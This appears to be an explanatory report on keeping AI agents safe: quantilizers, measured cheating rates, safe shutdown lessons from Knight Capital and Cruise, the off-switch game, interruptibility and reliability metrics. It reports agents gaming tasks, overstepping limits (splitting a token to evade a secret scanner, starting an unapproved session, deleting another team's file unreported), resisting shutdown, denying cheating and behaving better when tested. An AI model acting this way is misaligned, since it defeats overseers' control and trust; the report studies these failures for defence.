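If the accountants' expected harm is 0.0001 per action and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 per action. For example, one of 10,000 typical actions by the accountants might do one unit of harm. The system keeps the best 100 actions and picks one of them at random, so its chance of picking the harmful one is at most 1 in 100. An ordinary maximiser has no such limit, because the action it ranks highest could be one that no accountant would ever take.

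A developer can build a rough version by drawing 100 proposals from a language model and running the highest-scoring one. The expected harm is then at most 100 times that of a single proposal. This is useful only if the model is safe enough to serve as the trusted source.

The guarantee can fail to protect anyone in several ways. The accountants' record may come from ordinary weeks, and their usual actions could be much riskier when a fraudster is sending forged invoices. The limit is also weak when harmful actions score well. Suppose programmers cheat in 1% of their submissions by hard-coding the answers to the tests, and only those submissions pass every test. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 that ranks submissions by tests passed would then cheat every time. The limit allows this because it is 100 times the programmers' 1% rate, or 100%.

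Long tasks are a greater problem. Suppose that in one job out of 10,000, an accountant copies a customer list into a folder and later publishes the folder. If the system chooses each step separately, each can become 100 times as likely, so the pair can become 10,000 times as likely and could happen on every job. Over T steps, the factor grows from 1/q to (1/q)^T. Choosing among the accountants' complete plans would keep the factor at 1/q, but the system couldn't adapt to what it found along the way.

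A larger q gives a stronger guarantee but makes the system act more like the accountants, and at q = 1 it just imitates them.

### What developers train instead

Neither OpenAI's account of its long-running model nor Anthropic's account of auto mode describes an impact penalty or a quantilizer. Reachability has had more influence on the software around the model, or at least has a close parallel there. To assign Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes, people judge for each tool roughly what the grid-world formula would calculate.

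Developers also try to train particular habits into the models themselves. The first is asking before doing something the user may not want. Trinh and colleagues successfully trained a small model to do this by rewarding good questions. OpenAI says it took steps to reduce its long-running model's tendency to act without permission, but it gives no before-and-after rates.

Models can also be trained to remember early instructions. OpenAI found that its models became worse at this on long runs, and that training them for it produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. That training can't help if the harness has already dropped the instruction from the text the model receives.

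Developers also want the agent to treat a refusal as a boundary, and auto mode's denial messages include an instruction to do so. Otherwise, a capable agent may treat the block as one more technical problem. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked a command from the long-running model because it contained an access token. The model split the token in two and had the program rejoin the pieces as it ran. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

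OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access with new safeguards. But in its replay tests, the model once started a second Codex session with approvals turned off, which the job didn't require.

Plain instructions also reduce unwanted behaviour but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more under some of the warnings, though some of those increases may be chance because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

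Some apparent cheating comes from unclear rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which a model plays chess to show "your ability" with a chess program available on the same machine. GPT-6 Astra used the program in all 20 games. After Hoang added that ability meant the model's own reasoning, the model played five games without the program and lost them all. Yang and colleagues similarly found that agents stayed within limits when the request stated them.

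### How often models break the rules

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
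| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses "cheating" broadly, to cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. That could equally count as an overeager action or an honest mistake.

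The broad definition makes the tracker more relevant to ordinary users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 1.2% as tampering with tests. The complaints are unverified, and they can't show how often problems occur because the collection doesn't count the runs that went well.

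Gray Swan's estimates are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a gap of a few points between two models could easily be chance, but the gap between 4% and 60% is far too large for that. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A different test can give the same model a very different score. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie on Gray Swan's tracker. In a separate post on testing models, Anthropic warns that some differences between models may arise because researchers haven't found the version of a test most likely to make each one fail.

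All five models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated at least sometimes, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the model that searched the records for cheating may have missed some cases. When questioned afterwards, the models often didn't admit to cheating, so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

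### Can trained restraint be relied on?

There is good evidence that AI models are getting better at holding back. On Gray Swan's tracker, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models have cheating rates of 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, though a "Flash" model may not be a fair comparison. The best models now break the rules rarely enough that a designer can gain a lot of safety just by choosing one of them.

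The trend isn't uniform, however. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute simulated every action and turned off the safeguards that would normally block such behaviour, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what would happen in normal use.

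A model may also score low because it recognises that it is being tested. In one of peralice's scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence only lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, tests will make newer models look more restrained than they are in use.

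Restraint may also weaken as tasks get harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on standard tasks took them more often on harder ones. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly. If so, restraint is least dependable on the difficult tasks that people most want to give an autonomous agent.

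Other agents can also undermine a system's restraint. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. A company that runs agents in teams should therefore keep rejected work out of their shared record, and shouldn't assume that a model tested alone will behave the same way in a team.

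MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes break an instruction not to cheat even as they mention it in their reasoning. Research on penalties and quantilizers aims instead for a decision rule with known properties, but nobody has shown how to calculate a trustworthy impact penalty for an agent with access to email and a company database.

For now, trained restraint works best alongside outside limits. For example, in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the rate of cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

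## How can a running system be stopped safely?

Limits outside the agent should include a way to stop it while it is working. The easy first step is to have the harness stop carrying out the model's tool calls, so the model can't start anything new. But anything the agent has already started may continue, such as a background script, a job scheduled for midnight, or a second agent working on part of the task.

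Suppose a company discovers that its invoice agent is paying forged invoices. Stopping it properly takes five steps:

1. Block new actions, so that the harness refuses every further tool call.
2. Find everything else that is running, including copies on other machines and sub-agents, which are agents that the first one started.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, so that anything the search missed can't reach the bank.
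4. Deal with half-finished actions, such as a payment the bank hasn't confirmed.
5. Leave the system in a fallback state. For example, new invoices could wait in a queue while an employee pays the urgent ones by hand.

The second step is difficult if nobody has kept a list. For example, when OpenAI's long-running model started a second Codex session, a stop that ended only the first might have missed it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, argues that users should be able to shut down every sub-agent their agent starts. It also suggests that the company running the service and the owner of the computers should be able to stop an agent, in case the user can't or won't. Both would then need to know roughly which agents they are hosting, which could intrude on users' privacy.

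Revoking credentials can also stop one type of action without ending the run. The company could revoke the agent's access to the bank but let it keep reading invoices.

An agent should prepare for being stopped partway through a task. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, someone stops an agent after it has invited two of the five people for a meeting. They propose that the agent prepare a fallback before it begins, such as a script that tells the people already invited that the meeting may not happen. The script has to work after the agent has lost its credentials, so it needs a separate credential that only lets it send that message.

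A payment is harder to stop safely because the stop may come after the agent has sent the request but before the bank replies. The company then doesn't know whether the money has moved. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, unless each payment carries a unique reference that lets the bank reject a duplicate.

Shavit and colleagues concede that a complicated job might need a second agent to wind it down. The company might then need to stop that agent too, so a simple fallback is better wherever one will do.

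### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had no working way to stop its trading software when it malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with an update to the software that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order activated it.

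That function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and hadn't retested the function, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left holding unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and owing other shares worth about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on them.

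Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the software, so exceeding it didn't stop the orders.

Knight had no procedure for halting the software and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technical staff looked for the fault while trading continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

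Knight would have lost some business by disconnecting first and looking for the fault afterwards, but far less than $10 million a minute. That choice is hard to make under pressure, so a company should decide in advance who may stop a system and what should trigger the stop. An automatic trigger is faster than a person. Knight already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, and auto mode's limit on repeated denials is a similar trigger for a coding agent.

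Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight made changes to prevent that fault but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### The minimal risk condition

Disconnecting is a good fallback for a broker, but a car on a motorway can't simply switch off, so engineers design driverless cars to reach a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. The car might have to stop because of a mechanical breakdown or because it has left the conditions it was designed for.

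The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the risk need not be the lowest possible. An analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a driving system can reach from the one people should expect it to reach, given the vehicle and its surroundings. If a software fault leaves a car able to stop only in a live traffic lane, even though the hard shoulder beside it is clear, stopping in the lane is the safest condition the car can reach. The driving system has still failed, because people should expect it to reach the shoulder.

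A software agent can also stop without stopping safely, as when a payroll agent halts with an error after paying half the staff. The company should expect a design that either completes the run or leaves a clear record of who is still unpaid.

### When the stopping manoeuvre does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from reports Cruise commissioned.

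| Time after the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly identified a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi came to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | The taxi began pulling over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected to the taxi's video and audio while it was still moving |
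| 5.8 seconds | The software detected wheel slip and began to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 seconds | The taxi stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The taxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software chose between pulling over and staying still after a collision based on factors such as where the impact was and who was involved. In this case, the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors, which contributed to the wrong diagnosis. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. Wheel slip cut it short, although the software never recognised that a person was causing the slip.

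The technical report that Cruise commissioned accepted that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited briefly for remote staff. Even a five-second wait would have given them time to connect, and one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

Waiting can also cause problems, as when Waymo's cars added to the congestion during San Francisco's power cut. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged a design that moved out of the way quickly. But a blocked lane usually just delays other drivers, while moving a car with a person underneath can severely injure that person.

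A system may need several fallback states, and it may misjudge which one fits. If it can't tell what has happened, it should choose the state whose worst case is least harmful. For a self-driving car after an unexplained impact on a city street, that usually means staying still, though on a fast motorway it might not.

Software agents can do damage when they clean up after an error. Suppose an agent's update to a shop's database appears to fail, and its fallback is to restore the previous night's copy. If the update had worked, the restore would erase every order customers had placed since that copy was made. A safer default is to stop changing the database, keep all the records, and call someone.

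Cruise chose to keep its other cars running after the crash, although they could have made the same mistake. Its chief executive described the crash as an "extremely rare event". California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. NHTSA (2023) lists 950 units in the recall that followed and warns that a car that moves after a crash can increase the risk of injury.

Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but staff abandoned it during one because it was "too manually intensive", according to at least one person interviewed for a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) submitted to a California regulator. Koopman recommends practicing such plans regularly. For a software agent, a drill could be to stop a harmless test job and check ten minutes later whether anything is still running.

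### Why a system might resist being stopped

Knight's software and Cruise's taxi had no reason to avoid being stopped, but a system that pursues a goal might. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so disabling the switch would help it succeed, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would do better by leaving its off switch alone. The robot can act at once and bypass its human overseer, propose the action and wait while the overseer decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. Its goal is to benefit the overseer, but it isn't sure what would do so.

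Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the overseer and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If the overseer always recognises a bad action and stops it, the choices have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Switch itself off: 0

The robot does best by waiting, because the overseer's veto prevents an expected loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfect overseer, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain the action is good, it gains nothing from the veto. The robot's reason to accept correction therefore comes from its uncertainty about what people want.

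The result changes when the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer allows every good action but stops only 13.6% of bad ones, like the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.864 × 0.4 × 10 ≈ 2.5.

Waiting is then only about 0.5 better than acting at once. If the same overseer also refuses 10% of good actions, the value of waiting falls to about 1.9, and the robot does better by bypassing the overseer. In this example, bypassing becomes the better choice once the overseer refuses more than about 9% of good actions. Careless oversight therefore lets harm through and weakens the robot's reason to accept oversight.

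Sometimes a system shouldn't let a person stop it. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that a robot could wrongly decide that a competent adult shouldn't have one either.

According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), designers need a robot that is neither too sure nor too unsure of what people want. If it is too sure, and knows that people make mistakes, it has less reason to let them switch it off. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then keep waiting for permission and get little done.

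The argument depends on strong assumptions. The robot must aim to benefit the overseer, because a robot with a different goal gains nothing from a veto that serves the overseer's interests. The overseer must understand what the robot is about to do, and waiting must do no harm. The model also covers only a single decision in which the overseer is the robot's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

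Language models don't choose actions by this calculation, so the proof doesn't show how they will behave. In tests published by Palisade Research in 2025, some models interfered with a shutdown script even when told to allow it, while others complied. A stop should therefore work whether or not the model complies. The software that ends the run should sit outside the sandbox, under an account the agent has no permission to change.

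### How interruptions can distort learning

A system that learns by trial and error may also learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the job, an outdoor trip is worth only 0.5 points on average. The robot then learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

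Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though no one will interrupt it again. They first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own behaviour. For example, an interrupted robot records that it took the action "stop", rather than that it tried to carry a box and failed.

The result then depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how good an action is by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

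- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, ignoring the usual discount for later rewards. Q-learning values the trip at 1 even if someone stops the robot, because carrying a box was still the best action available. Sarsa values it at 1 when the robot carries the box and 0 when someone stops it, which averages 0.5. That is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so a robot using Sarsa stays indoors.

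Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, it should use the value of an action the robot's own strategy chooses instead of the value of the action the person forced on it. Once the robot has learned that carrying the box is best, the trip is worth 1 again.

The proofs for these two methods assume that the robot faces a limited number of situations and can keep revisiting all of them. Interruptions also can't be certain while the robot is learning, so their probability can approach 100% only gradually. If someone always stopped the robot at the door, it would never discover what is outside.

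Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way, and named policy search as an uncertain case. Policy search adjusts a system's behaviour directly, without first estimating the value of each action, and developers commonly train language models with such methods. If a model gets no reward whenever a monitor stops its run, it may learn to avoid the dangerous action, but it may also learn to hide the action from the monitor.

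Planned stops need a different solution, because agents should take them into account rather than act as though they will never come. If a company shuts its agents down for maintenance at 2 a.m. every night, a payroll agent should not start a long run of payments at 1:55.

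## How reliable is a long sequence of steps?

How often an agent goes wrong depends partly on how many steps the job takes. If every step has to succeed, and each one succeeds independently with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

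An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would therefore finish a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time. To finish 90% of such jobs, it needs to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

This formula underestimates how often an agent succeeds if it can notice an error and try again. Suppose a team splits the 100-step job into ten stages and runs an automatic test after each one. A ten-step stage succeeds 90.4% of the time. If the test catches every failure and the agent gets one retry per stage, both attempts fail only 0.9% of the time. The whole job then succeeds about 91% of the time instead of 37%.

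Retries help less when failures share a cause. An agent that has read 3/4 as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April will probably read it the same way again. If half of the failed stages have a cause that also makes the retry fail, the job succeeds only about 58% of the time. The test may also miss the error if the agent wrote it with the same misreading.

Shared causes also make errors cluster in the same runs. If a misunderstanding ruined every step in 1% of runs and the other runs were perfect, each step would succeed 99% of the time on average, and 99% of complete runs would succeed too. Designers can't tell from the success rate per step how often complete runs succeed, so they have to measure complete runs.

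### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running each task once gives an agent's average success rate, but it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

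Suppose two agents repeatedly attempt the same ten customer-service tasks. Agent A always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt.

| | One run | At least one of eight runs (pass@8) | All eight runs (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

Pass@8 is a sensible measure if someone can generate eight attempts and keep one that works, as with code that has good tests. Agent B scores nearly perfectly on it. But an agent that issues refunds gets one attempt per customer, and Agent B will mishandle 40% of refunds with no pattern to the failures. Agent A also fails 40% of the tasks, but a company can identify those four tasks and give them to people.

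In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, the agent has tools and a written policy, and software compares the final database with the correct one. Even the best agents of 2024, such as those built on GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail part of the benchmark, their pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

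The evaluator METR measures how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

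METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve reaches 80%. Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of five hours. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is 75 minutes. If b is 0.5, it is only 19 minutes. Models with the same headline figure can therefore differ widely in how much work they can do dependably.

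Even an 80% success rate is low for unattended work. If jobs were independent, an agent with that rate would complete five in a row only about a third of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A horizon also averages over tasks the agent finds easy and tasks it can't do. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, a task still has a one-in-three chance of being mixed after one successful run.

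METR's tasks are now too short to measure recent models reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figures for slightly older models are more reliable but still imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

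In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) estimates that the leading models had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success as of 1 September 2026, based on converting scores on a general index of benchmarks into METR's measure. This estimate extrapolates well past the 16 hours that METR considers measurable, so it is a poor basis for deciding how long to leave an agent alone.

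The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that how people estimate those times hardly affects how fast horizons double. The horizons themselves are less certain, because they would change by a factor of 2.3 if the estimates were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ. The trend is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that a given model can handle a three-hour job.

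### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a success rate leaves out most of what a company needs to know before relying on an agent. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured it |
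|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changes in the environment, reworded requests | Added time-outs and errors, renamed and reformatted data, paraphrased each request five ways |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
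| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Had a language model search each run's record for broken rules and errors |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answer keys.

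Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. For T tasks, where p_t is the share of runs in which the agent solves task t, it is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs or in none. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. By design, the measure doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. It also slightly overstates consistency. With five runs, a task that the agent solves half the time would score 0.2 on average, because four or five of the runs will sometimes match by chance.

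Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. The researchers sort N tasks into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b. Suppose an agent is 90% confident about 50 tasks and solves 35 of them (70%), and is 60% confident about another 50 and solves 30 (60%). The gaps are 20 points and zero, which average to 10 points, so its calibration is 0.9.

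Even when an agent is well calibrated, its confidence may not help a user decide which answers to check. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and claims 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for failures and successes. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates the two, as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome across tasks.

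Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents often failed at tasks they had solved in other runs. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

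The results on predictability matter most for an agent that has to decide when to ask for help. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks where the agent was least confident usually raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company that uses an agent's stated confidence to choose which cases to review could therefore be reviewing close to a random sample.

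Rewording a request caused more trouble than technical faults did. The researchers paraphrased requests to imitate the way people type, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. These paraphrases sharply lowered several models' success on GAIA, but most of the leading models handled them well on τ-bench. An agent in τ-bench has only a few valid ways to act on a request, whereas a change in wording may lead an agent on the open web to start an entirely different search.

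Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum when tools failed, but this is weak evidence that they can recover from failures, because the test was mild. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, and their published code then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The test also didn't include faults in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong answer, which are more damaging.

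Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but keep safety out of it. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would do well on any average, so they treat safety as a separate requirement. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

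This score can hide the same problem. An agent that deletes a database in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1), the same as an agent that makes a minor slip in 4% of its tasks (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). A company should therefore count severe violations directly. Recent models broke the rules less often in τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all the models.

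The study is limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single harness for each. It also relied on GPT-4o, an old model, to judge safety violations. Even so, the low consistency scores suggest that a more accurate model is not necessarily ready to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

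### The same agents on different tasks

An agent's reliability also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

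Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager who saw only the overall success rate might give an agent too little freedom to monitor training runs and far too much to write this code.

Task length explains little of the difference in success rates. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%. The actual rate for tasks about twice as long was 35%. This could happen if agents are good at some kinds of task and bad at others, as GPT-5 was in METR's tests. Researchers may also be more careful about which long tasks they hand over.

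Agents do much worse on these internal tasks than benchmarks suggest. Naam calculated an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and about 9 minutes from similar Google data. For the same models, estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that software can check, while a researcher's request may depend on an earlier conversation or a half-finished experiment.

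The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's rates are estimates, and researchers may sometimes intervene when the agent would have succeeded alone, or ask for something that nobody could do. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold gap. Before leaving an agent to work alone, a company should measure how well the agent does on a sample of the company's own jobs, sorted by type.

METR's latest evaluations of public models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), point to a similar weakness. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued on work that software can check, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful.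 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work that requires judgement is also risky to delegate because no automatic test can detect a failure so that the agent can try again.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A company may care less about an agent's average success than about one rare disaster, such as a payment to the wrong account. Suppose the agent completes n independent runs without that failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. For large n, it is approximately

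3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so the company needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

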